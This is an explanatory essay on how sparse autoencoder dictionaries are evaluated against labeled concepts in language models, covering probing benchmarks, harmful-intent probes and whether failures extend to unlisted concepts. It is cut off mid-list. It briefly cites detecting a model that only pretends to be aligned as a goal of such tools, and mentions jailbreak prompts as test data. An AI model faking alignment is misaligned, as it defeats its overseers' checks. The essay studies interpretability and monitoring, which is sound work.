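# Labeled concepts as a sample: what they show about a sparse dictionary's coverage of unknown concepts

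## Sparse dictionaries, labeled concepts and unknown concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to break that activity into pieces a person can interpret. Training produces a dictionary, which is a long list of directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept inside the larger network, such as Arabic text or the Byzantine Empire. They check dictionaries against labeled concepts, which are concepts that people have named and have examples for, with each example marked as containing the concept or not. Dictionaries often do badly on these checks. One could infer that a dictionary that misses many labeled concepts probably also misses many that nobody has labeled.

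The step matters because much of the case for SAEs rests on concepts that nobody has listed. Investigators who want to detect a concept they can already name have other tools, most of which need fewer resources. They lack a way to find concepts they did not anticipate, and nobody can score a dictionary directly on unlisted concepts, so the labeled ones serve as a sample of the rest. How good a sample they are depends partly on what it means for a dictionary to "miss" a concept and for a concept to be "unknown", and researchers use both words in more than one way.

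### Activations, directions and superposition

When a language model processes a text, each layer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, the activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. Most entries do not correspond to a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early Anthropic paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

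The usual alternative is to treat concepts as directions in the space of activations. An activation vector x is then a weighted sum,

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each f is the direction of one concept and each a measures how strongly that concept is present. On any given input nearly all the weights are zero, since one sentence touches on very few of the things a model can represent.

Superposition is the hypothesis that m, the number of concepts, is larger than n, the number of dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but when n is large it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. These directions overlap slightly, which causes interference, meaning that a reading along one direction includes small contributions from the others. The interference stays small when few concepts are active at once, so a network can represent many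 more concepts than it has neurons.

Undoing the packing is hard. There are more unknown weights than numbers in x, so infinitely many combinations would reproduce the same vector, and only the assumption that most weights are zero narrows the choice. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, so practical methods look for approximate solutions. Bricken and colleagues chose the sparse autoencoder partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover concepts that the model itself cannot access.

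### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list z of mostly zero values, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the original:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of z is one latent's activation, which the encoder recomputes for every input. Each latent also has a fixed direction, which is its column in D. The columns together make up the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

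Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and its approximation. The other term is the sparsity term, the sum of the latents' activations. The constant λ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted relative to accuracy. Some later designs drop the sparsity term and keep only the largest few activations on each input.

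This loss uses no labels or human words. It rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents. Whether the latents match any particular set of concepts is "a separate endpoint", according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies. The latents also have no names. Because there are far too many for people to inspect, a language model usually looks at the inputs on which each latent fires most strongly and guesses what they share. The guesses can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a latent that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly but had the automatic description "names of researchers and scientific authors". The dictionary contained the concept, but someone searching the descriptions for it would not have found it.

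### Dense and sparse probes

Researchers who have labels don't need to rely on descriptions. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internals to predict whether an input contains a given concept. A dense probe uses the full activation vector, while a sparse probe uses only a few latents.

To build their probes, Kantamneni and colleagues ran the model on every labeled prompt and recorded the activation vector at the last token. For the dense probe, they fitted a logistic regression to those vectors. For the sparse probe, they first passed the vectors through the SAE's encoder. For each latent, they then computed the difference between its average activation on prompts with the concept and on prompts without it. They kept the k latents with the largest absolute differences and fitted a logistic regression to those alone. They mostly used k = 16 or k = 128, out of dictionaries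 with up to a million latents. They scored both kinds of probe by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The dense probe is a reference point. If it fails too, the activations may not contain the information in any simple form, and the failure can't fairly be attributed to the dictionary. If the dense probe succeeds and the sparse one fails, the information was in the activations but the chosen latents do not carry it. The gap can be wide. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in a few easy classes, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a score of 0.998 for a linear classifier on the original activations, against 0.897 and 0.752 for the best combinations of latents from two types of SAE. The classifier and the latent combinations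 did not have the same supervision, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide.

An SAE may still have captured a concept even if probes built on it do worse than dense probes. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in an exchange about such tests that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable parts might not yield probes that generalize much better than dense ones. That seems right, because comparing probes measures how useful the SAE is for classification, and whether it recovered the concept needs a separate criterion.

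### When a concept counts as recovered

At least three criteria are in use, and they can disagree about the same dictionary.

One criterion compares directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) score each concept by the highest cosine similarity between its true direction and any latent's direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They report how many concepts score above 0.8. This criterion is precise, but investigators know the true directions only for artificial data they generated themselves.

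Under a second criterion, a concept is covered if a single latent detects it with an AUC or similar score above a threshold. Under a third, a few latents can detect the concept together, as in a sparse probe.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) test dictionaries for vision models on annotated bird photographs in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They give an example where the single-latent and group criteria disagree. A dictionary might have no latent for "striped belly", but one for stripes and another for the belly region. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 photographs show a striped belly. The stripe latent fires on 250 photographs and the belly latent on 400. Each fires on all 100 striped bellies, and the two fire together on 120 photographs. A common score is F1, which combines precision (the share of firings that are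 correct) with recall (the share of true cases caught). The stripe latent has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.40, so its F1 is 0.57. The belly latent's F1 is 0.40. Requiring both to fire gives an F1 of 0.91. If the threshold is 0.8, the dictionary fails the single-latent criterion and passes the group criterion.

It can also fail on direction. If the stripe and belly directions are perpendicular, the network might represent a striped belly by adding them in equal parts. The sum then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, which is below 0.8.

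The group criterion also requires choosing how to combine the latents. Klotz and colleagues' matching procedure counts a group as active when any member fires, which suits a concept that the dictionary has split into subtypes, each with its own latent. In the invented example, the group would fire 530 times and have an F1 of 0.32 under this rule. A logistic regression on the same two latents could instead learn to require both to fire.

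Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that they had tried to use a sparse dictionary's latents to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. No single latent could fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together could, and they also did well on fresh examples of the same kind. They did distinctly worse on prompts from other datasets that used new jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). A dense probe was nearly perfect throughout. Whether the dictionary had recovered harmful intent therefore depends on how many latents one allows and which inputs one tests. The choice of inputs matters for single latents too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for the phrase "living room" whose AUC fell from 0.99 on English prompts to 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French.

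Conversely, a latent can point in the right direction but fire on the wrong inputs. The decoder sets a latent's direction, while the encoder determines when it fires. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) stresses that finding the right activations is difficult even when the dictionary is fixed and known. The nearly linear encoder of a typical SAE may be too weak to do so. Absorption, in which a more specific latent takes over part of a general latent's firing, can also keep a latent with the right direction from firing on inputs it should cover.

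These differences affect how strong the evidence from a pass or a fail is. The group criterion is lenient, and it becomes more lenient as the group or the dictionary grows, because a larger pool offers more chance matches. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs while holding either the encoder or the dictionary's directions at or near random values, and these scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. So a pass on the group criterion is weak evidence that training found the concept. A fail on the group criterion is stronger evidence that the concept is missing than a fail on the single-latent criterion, because a dictionary can fail the latter just by splitting the concept between two latents. Coverage, the share of a set of concepts that a dictionary recovers,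 therefore depends on the criterion used, and a coverage figure has little meaning unless that criterion is reported with it.

### Three senses of "unknown"

For the inference from listed to unlisted concepts, an unknown concept is one that the model represents but that is on none of the evaluator's lists. Writers on SAEs often mean something weaker. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recommend SAEs as tools for discovery, and they explain in a footnote that a concept is unknown when the researcher "cannot specify the particular concept that answers their question". Unknown concepts in this sense are outputs of an investigation, while known concepts are inputs to it. Their example is surprise, which everyone is familiar with, though a researcher may not know beforehand that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

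A stronger sense covers concepts that people could easily name but that nobody thought to list. Kantamneni and colleagues found one in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A latent that fired mostly on periods and other punctuation did surprisingly well at the task, and on inspection the AI texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space. An ordinary dense probe, applied to a large body of other text, led to the same finding. A final period is easy to name, but nobody had it in mind when they assembled the data. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes the general point about image models that methods starting from human-defined concepts miss trends the user does not register.

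In the strongest sense, an unknown concept is model-native, meaning that the model computes with it but people have no ready word for it. Peng and colleagues exclude this sense by definition, because they identify concepts through descriptions in natural language. One of their examples comes close, though. When a language model added 36 and 59, researchers found an active latent for sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50. People can describe that concept once they have seen it, but probably nobody would have listed it beforehand. Smith and colleagues remark that the latents that activate on an arbitrary sentence do not seem to match crisp explanations. Some of those latents may be model-native concepts and others may be flawed versions of ordinary ones, and a person reading the examples has no easy way to tell which.

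The inference can hold for one of these senses and fail for another. In the weak sense, it may not require extrapolation, because surprise could itself be one of the labeled concepts. If a labeled test finds no trace of surprise in a dictionary, the dictionary is unlikely to reveal it in a study of headlines. The criterion still matters, since a patchy latent that fails as a detector may be good enough to give researchers the idea, and they can then check the headlines for surprise directly. For nameable concepts that nobody listed, the inference does require extrapolation, and it depends on whether the concepts people think to list are easier or harder to recover than the ones they overlook.

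A label requires a name, so no labeled list contains any model-native concepts. A score on labeled concepts is therefore evidence about model-native ones only under a further assumption about how the two kinds are related. A low score on labeled concepts might even accompany good coverage of model-native ones. Smith and colleagues consider one possible explanation for their result in which the model has no basic concept of harmful intent, the dense probe assembled one from many other concepts, and the SAE was working as intended. If so, the dictionary could score badly on the human concept because it had found the model's own units.

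## How dictionaries scored on labeled concepts and how those concepts were chosen

Sparse dictionaries have scored poorly on most tests with labeled concepts, but the meaning of a low score depends on how the researchers chose the concepts. Some collected existing datasets, some picked a single concept that matters for safety, and others took concepts from descriptions of the dictionary's own latents.

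### Lists built from existing datasets

Sparse probing began as a way to find individual neurons that respond to particular contexts, and Gao and colleagues adapted it to SAEs in 2024. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made it one of eight measures in a standard test suite and ran the suite on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The paper concentrated on the strictest version of sparse probing, in which the probe may use only one latent per concept.

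The five sparse-probing datasets cover people's professions, product categories and sentiment, human languages, programming languages, and news topics. These are common subjects in ordinary text, and large labeled collections exist for all of them. Karvonen and colleagues also wanted every evaluation to finish within an hour or two per SAE, which favors concepts that already have labels. Other measures in the suite use narrower lists, such as the first letter of a word or the country a city is in. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries, scored best at detecting concepts, even though they reconstruct activations slightly worse than other designs do.

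Kantamneni and colleagues wanted a broader and harder list. Subhash and Josh, the project's two lead authors, write in their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they hoped to avoid "street-lighting effects", meaning searching only where it is easiest to look. Each of their 113 datasets is built around a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions are as simple as whether the text contains the phrase "blood pressure". Others concern whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, or whether an answer to a science question is correct.

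The list is still less varied than its length suggests. Kantamneni and colleagues first collected the datasets for other purposes and later discarded some, leaving 113. Of these, 53 come from two earlier studies, led by Wes Gurnee, of what language models represent internally. They include 21 two-word phrases, nine facts about people from Wikidata, and questions about where places are. Interpretability researchers had already worked with these concepts, which probably biases the list toward concepts that models represent fairly simply. Many datasets also come in families, such as three each on New York boroughs, US states and US time zones. A dictionary that does well on one member of a family is likely to do well on the others, so the list contains fewer than 113 independent tests.

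The choice of concept list can change a dictionary's score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested one SAE with about 65,000 latents on both SAEBench's five datasets and the 113 that the suite's maintainers had since added. The SAE came from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

| Latents per concept | Mean accuracy, 5 datasets | Mean accuracy, 113 datasets |
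|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The longer list looks easier than the shorter one when the probe is allowed to use one latent, but harder when it is allowed to use five. The two tests also fit their probes differently, so the difference in scores may not come entirely from the lists.

### Whether SAE probes add anything to ordinary ones

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether having an SAE helps someone who needs a probe. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of Gemma-2-2B, and took activations from layer 20, where ordinary probes did best on average. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of classifier on the full activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbors and a small neural network. They chose the one with the highest validation AUC and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with sparse probes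 added to the candidates. The change in test AUC measures how much the SAE contributed.

This design prevents an error that misled the team early on, when they compared methods by their best test scores and SAEs seemed to have an advantage on some noisy datasets. When they instead chose a method by its validation score, as a real user would, they could not reliably predict which method would do better. Subhash and Josh concluded that their earlier successes were probably luck.

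With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. That result did not surprise the researchers, since a dense probe has little trouble when data are plentiful. They expected SAEs to help where a dense probe might learn the wrong thing, so they set up four harder regimes:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
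- **Unbalanced classes:** positive examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- **Noisy labels:** the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Shifted inputs:** for eight datasets, the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. The researchers translated some prompts into other languages and replaced some historical figures with cartoon characters.

They used the same selection procedure for scarce data and unbalanced classes. In the other two regimes, the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression. Sparse probes did better on some individual datasets but did not improve the average in any regime.

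The researchers also examined an earlier positive result. Bricken and colleagues had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed dense ones at detecting biology-related misuse. They had taken each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. On a random subset of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach:

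| SAE probe | Ordinary probe | Share of datasets where the SAE probe did better |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of last token and all tokens | Better of last token and all tokens | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent gain disappeared once the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt, but the SAE probes kept an advantage on a few datasets.

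These percentages don't measure coverage, because a probe on a good latent can still lose to a dense probe. Two other findings are more direct evidence of what the dictionaries contain. Dictionary size made little difference to the average score, even between about 16,000 and a million latents. If the dictionaries had failed mainly because they lacked room for the concepts on this list, larger ones should have scored clearly better. Scores also rose only slightly across eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024, and the trend was not statistically significant.

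### One concept chosen for its importance

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested a single concept, harmful intent in a user's prompt. They wanted a task that they could measure objectively, that people outside interpretability care about, and that they expected to favor SAEs. Their label depends on what the user wants, regardless of whether the model complies.

The probes' training set had about 4,000 prompts. Some were harmful requests, including disguised ones, and the rest were harmless, including some that looked harmful. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used different disguises, to test whether the probes had learned the concept or only the style of the training set. The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, so the activations clearly contained information about whether a request was harmful.

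The sparse probes needed about 20 latents to fit the training prompts and then generalized worse. One possible reason is that the information was in the dictionary but spread over more latents than the probe was allowed to use. Another is that the dictionary had lost it. To check for lost information, Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, which draws on all the active latents. This probe scored within 0.002 of a probe on the original activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. So the dictionary as a whole had kept most of the information but lost some of what let the original probe generalize.

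Part of the problem was these SAEs' training data, rather than a weakness of SAEs in general. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on general text, without conversations in which the model itself replied. Smith and colleagues trained them further on such conversations, which closed about half of the gap to the dense probe. On the unfamiliar prompts, the loss from using the reconstruction shrank only from 0.048 to 0.039. Training new SAEs on conversations from scratch worked about as well as the extra training.

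The comparison probably also favored the dense probe a little. While inspecting latents, the researchers noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar giveaways before the main comparison, so the dense probe could not learn them either. They suspect they might not have noticed the problem without the SAE.

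Harmful intent may also be a poor example of a single concept because, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, its boundary depends partly on the values of whoever writes the labels. However, a probe trained on a vague or arbitrary label should generalize poorly to new datasets, and the dense probe generalized almost perfectly. The more serious limitation is that we can't infer from one concept how common such failures are, although the result is good evidence about harmful intent in these dictionaries.

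### Concepts taken from the dictionary's own latents

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma Scope SAEs on a much longer list of 500 concepts. It sampled them from the Gemma Scope descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts automatic descriptions of SAE latents. A concept could be on the list only if a language model had already examined a latent and decided that it stood for that concept, so almost no concept without a latent could be included.

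The list was thus preselected for coverage, and one might expect the dictionary to do well on it. For each concept, a language model wrote most of the labeled texts, with 144 for training and about 72 for testing. Some of the test texts were deliberately difficult and used a related word in a different sense. Wu and colleagues then measured how well various methods could tell which texts contained the concept:

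| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the average activations of positive and negative examples | 0.942 |
| Dense probe | 0.940 |
| Best latent, chosen with the training labels | 0.917 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.914 |
| Latent whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 |

The score of 0.695, now a well-known example of poor SAE performance, rose to 0.917 when the researchers used the labels instead of the descriptions to find the best latent. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the descriptions. For many concepts, the dictionary contained a latent that could detect them, but the description had pointed to a different one.

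The higher figure also needs some caution. A classifier that only counted words scored almost the same, so a latent could do well by responding to a few typical words without representing anything more general. Wu and colleagues observe that the automatic descriptions lean toward particular words and miss higher-level abstractions. The list has the same bias, so it shows little about whether dictionaries cover abstract concepts. It also shows almost nothing about how many concepts have no latent.

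AxBench also tests steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its output includes a chosen concept. A language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, and the overall score combined the three ratings. Asking for the concept in a prompt scored 0.894 on average. LoRA, a light form of finetuning, scored 0.615, and SAE latents scored 0.165. Using the labels to choose latents did not help, with a score of 0.157, so a latent that detects a concept well may be of little use for producing it.

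### Better results from choosing the latents and the concepts

Later work has been more favorable to SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on automatic descriptions. They used tags that people gave their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For every pair of a tag and a latent, they measured how well the latent's activity on a post predicted the tag, using an F1 score adjusted for how common each tag is.

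They then dropped tags with fewer than about 50 posts and latents that did poorly on a score from Arad and colleagues (2025), which estimates how strongly a latent can influence the model's output. They kept the 50 best matches from the remaining pairs. On several forums, steering with these latents worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting. In AxBench, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on the same model, while SAE latents had scored below 0.2. Filtering by Arad and colleagues' score contributed only modestly to the improvement, so most of it must have come from something else.

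Some of the improvement probably came from better descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen found that people's tags described the latents' effects much more accurately than Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions did. Some may have come from easier concepts, since prompting, which does not use the SAE, also improved on the new list. The researchers suggest that the simpler labels were easier for the model to interpret.

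The filter also matters a great deal, because Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for each of their 500 concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any tag that no latent matched well. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that a dictionary contains some latents that both detect and produce a nameable concept, but not how many tags had such a latent, because tags without one were dropped before the test. The minimum number of posts may also have favored tags that had a matching latent. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that popular topics on a forum are probably also common in an SAE's training data, and that an SAE is more likely to learn common topics.

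### How well partly random dictionaries do

A good score on labeled concepts suggests that an SAE has learned them only if an SAE that had not learned them would score worse. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with the partly random SAEs mentioned earlier. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained the encoder as usual. In another, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A third version had a fixed random encoder and trainable directions.

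They compared these with fully trained SAEs on SAEBench's sparse-probing list and on a test of causal editing. In the editing test, the researchers take some of the latents' values from the word "Tokyo" and put them in place of those for "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it continues to say that people in Paris speak French. For one common SAE design with 73,728 latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the scores were:

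| SAE | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize a comparison that uses the best partly random version for each task, but no single version matched the trained SAE on both tasks. The gap in probing was also wider at layer 19, where the trained SAE scored 0.81 and the best alternative 0.76. Across all the designs, layers and models they tested for significance, the trained SAE did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. So training helps, but a large part of the score above 0.5, the level of guessing, can be achieved without it.

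Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the chance matches that a large dictionary offers. Another reason is that these SAEs were only partly random. Sparse probes depend on the encoder, and the version with fixed random directions could still learn its encoder. The version with a random encoder is therefore a better test of chance matches in probing, and it scored 0.64, significantly below the trained SAE.

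The difference between 0.69 and 0.72 is also close to the smallest this test can detect. Chanin reran the test on one unchanged SAE with different random seeds, and estimates that two single-run scores must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Chanin's estimate for the 113 datasets is 0.004, so rerunning the comparison on them would show much more clearly how much an SAE gains from training.

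Klotz and colleagues use a stricter test for SAEs trained on image models. They match latents to the attributes that annotators marked in photographs, then create pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute and check whether the matched latents respond to the change. A latent that matched an attribute only because it detects the attribute's typical background should not respond. In their checks, their matching score and this test were the only measures that reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries tended to match the annotations better but to respond less well to the edited images. This suggests that some of the extra matches in a large dictionary are coincidences or result from attributes occurring together.

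### What a labeled test measures

A test on a labeled concept measures whether a few latents at one layer of a model can reproduce one set of human labels. The result is related to whether the dictionary contains the concept, but the two can differ for several reasons.

A concept may not be present at the layer the dictionary was trained on. A reader of Subhash and Josh's post objected that the team had used the same layer, layer 20, for all 113 datasets. If the model represents a concept clearly only at some other layer, even a perfect dictionary for layer 20 would have no latent for it. A dense probe could still score fairly well by combining many weakly related signals. Someone who replied to the comment accepted the point in principle but said they would be surprised if it made a big difference.

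Some of the labels may be wrong. One of the 113 datasets marks English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text with an AUC of only 0.76. Many of its apparent errors were ungrammatical sentences mislabeled as grammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority of the models disagreed with the original label on a quarter of them. On those sentences, the single latent agreed with the majority more often than a probe on 128 latents did, and that probe agreed more often than the dense probe.

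A latent can also score well on a concept without representing it. Another dataset labels headlines by whether they date from Barack Obama's presidency. The best single latent had an AUC of 0.78, but its automatic description was "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations". The description may be wrong, as others have been. If it is right, the latent's score came from some regularity in how the headlines were written, and the dictionary may have no latent for the period itself.

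Most of these studies report mean scores or comparisons with other methods. To work out the share of concepts recovered from either, a reader would also need the result for each concept and a threshold for counting it as recovered. For example, a dictionary would average 0.75 if it had a perfect latent for half the concepts, scoring 1.0, and nothing useful for the other half, scoring 0.5. A dictionary with a mediocre latent for every concept could have the same average.

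Finally, none of the researchers drew their concepts at random from everything that the model represents, since nobody has a list of that. Each way of choosing concepts favors some kinds over others:

| Test | Concepts | Where they came from | What the list selects for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues, sparse probing | Five datasets on professions, products and sentiment, languages, programming languages and news | Existing labeled collections | Common topics that are cheap to test |
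| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 yes-or-no questions about texts | Existing datasets, 53 of them from two earlier studies of language models | Properties that people can name, many of them already studied inside models, with some deliberately hard ones |
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent | The researchers' own choice | Practical importance and an expected advantage for SAEs |
| Wu and colleagues | 500 short descriptions | Automatic descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope SAEs | Concepts that already seem to have a latent, often tied to particular words |
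| Jørgensen and Hansen | Tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums | Users' own tags, filtered by how well a latent matches them | Popular topics that the dictionary covers well |
| Klotz and colleagues | Attributes and objects in images | Human annotators | Things that people can see and agree on |

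## Arguments for and against carrying the failures over to unknown concepts

Researchers have drawn different lessons from the scores on labeled concepts. Some have cut back their work on SAEs, while others recommend SAEs for finding concepts that nobody has listed. The critics mostly question whether SAEs are worth the effort, and rarely argue that a dictionary that misses labeled concepts must also miss unknown ones. Their reasons could support that argument, but only with further premises that the critics did not have to defend.

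### DeepMind's decision to deprioritize SAEs

In 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind would make fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They had reasoned that if SAEs would eventually serve ambitious goals, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, they should already be useful for something that simpler methods can't do. They ran the harmful-intent test to look for such a use. They found the result disheartening but wrote that it would not have changed their plans by itself.

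Researchers on separate projects had also found that SAEs did worse than simple methods at other kinds of probing, at steering and at unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). The few successes with clear baselines mostly came from niche or contrived settings. SAEs also had known defects, such as absorption and latents that fail to fire on many inputs they should cover. The team gave little weight to any single failure, but thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing successes should have been easier to find.

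This was a judgment about where to spend research effort, and it didn't rule out using SAEs for discovery. A later statement from the team, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, calls SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery but recommends building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study. The team also kept releasing dictionaries, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presents new SAEs for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models.

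Neel Nanda, who worked on the harmful-intent test, explained the difference in an exchange with Marks. People had hoped SAEs would find unanticipated concepts, represent them crisply and break activations down completely. Nanda said the team had tested crispness and completeness, and that finding unanticipated concepts remained promising. These hopes are connected, however, because an incomplete dictionary is missing some concepts, and those may include ones people didn't already know about.

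### One loss for every latent

The most direct argument for carrying the failures over starts from how training works:

- A single loss trains all of a dictionary's latents, and it uses no labels.
- Training therefore cannot favor or neglect a concept because people have labeled it.
- Dictionaries miss or distort many labeled concepts.
- So they probably miss or distort unlabeled concepts about as often.

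The premises are reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The loss ignores labels, but it depends on how common a concept is, and labeled concepts may be unusually common. Suppose a latent for a concept removes one unit of squared error from each input that contains it. The latent lowers the average loss by 0.01 if one input in 100 contains the concept, but by only 0.000001 if one in a million does. A dictionary with a limited number of latents should therefore cover common concepts first.

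Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a version of this. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list. If a dictionary is too small for the whole list but its reconstruction error is close to the best possible for its size, it approximately recovers the most prevalent concepts in its training data. Larger dictionaries add less prevalent ones. The result requires a suitable level of sparsity and data in which concepts do not always occur together.

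In their experiments on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger dictionary sizes, up to 131,072. The theory predicts this persistence, but persistence alone doesn't show that these latents stand for the most common concepts.

Because the same loss trains a dictionary on labeled and unlabeled concepts, both probably suffer from the same kinds of defect, such as absorption. But the shared loss gives no reason to expect those defects at the same rate. If unknown concepts are mostly rarer than labeled ones, applying the labeled concepts' failure rate to them underestimates how many the dictionary misses.

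### The gap between dense and sparse probes

Another argument uses the dense probe as a standard:

- A dense probe detects harmful intent almost perfectly, so the activations contain the information in a simple form.
- If the dictionary had found the right concepts, a few latents would detect harmful intent about as well.
- They do not, so the dictionary has not found the right concepts.
- A dictionary that fails on a concept this important probably fails on many others.

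Nanda defended most of this argument, but not its final step. Nanda would have accepted a slightly worse result for SAEs, but took a large gap to mean that they had not found the right concepts. Either harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or the SAEs were poor.

Marks rejects the assumption that a good dictionary would produce good sparse probes. On this view, the tests measure whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. They might not, even with a perfect dictionary, so a negative result counts against interpretability methods in general as much as against SAEs. Marks would accept a test in which people choose which latents the probe may use, based on their understanding of them.

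Smith and colleagues came to share some of this doubt. With enough data, a probe can ignore random noise, but it can still learn patterns that hold in the training set and fail elsewhere. They had expected sparse probes to prefer the real signal, but a dictionary may represent misleading patterns just as well as useful ones. For example, they found a latent for question marks while cleaning their data. A perfect dictionary would presumably contain an excellent one, and a sparse probe trained on the uncleaned data might well have relied on it.

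This reply weakens the inference from the gap, but it does not explain why a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. A perfect decomposition would reconstruct every activation exactly, so the dense probe's worse result is evidence against the dictionary whether or not sparse probes are a good idea, though it covers only one concept.

### Successes with simple concepts

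Smith and colleagues also noticed that the successes tended to involve fairly simple concepts, such as "is a regex". A regex, or regular expression, is a string of symbols that specifies a search pattern, and its unusual punctuation makes it easy to recognize. If dictionaries do well mainly on simple concepts, and the most important unknown concepts are complex, then dictionaries probably cover those concepts badly.

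Both premises need qualifying. Many unknown concepts are simple, like the final periods that distinguished ChatGPT's texts. The concepts that seem simple to a person may also differ from those that are simple for the model, as the latent for sums of roughly 40 plus roughly 50 suggests. Google DeepMind credits SAEs with some discoveries that seem less simple, including representations of whether a model can recall facts about a given entity. These are selected successes, so they show only that dictionaries can capture some complex concepts.

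Still, this argument has an advantage over the appeal to a shared loss because it does not assume that labeled and unknown concepts are alike. Researchers can also test its central claim by checking whether recovery falls as labeled concepts become more complex.

### How an ideal dictionary could score badly

Demian Till, the reader who objected to using one layer for all 113 datasets, imagined a dictionary that had found every concept at a layer in its most basic form. Each latent would point in exactly the right direction, and there would be no reconstruction error. Even this dictionary might do badly in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, for any of three reasons:

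- The model may represent the concept clearly only at another layer.
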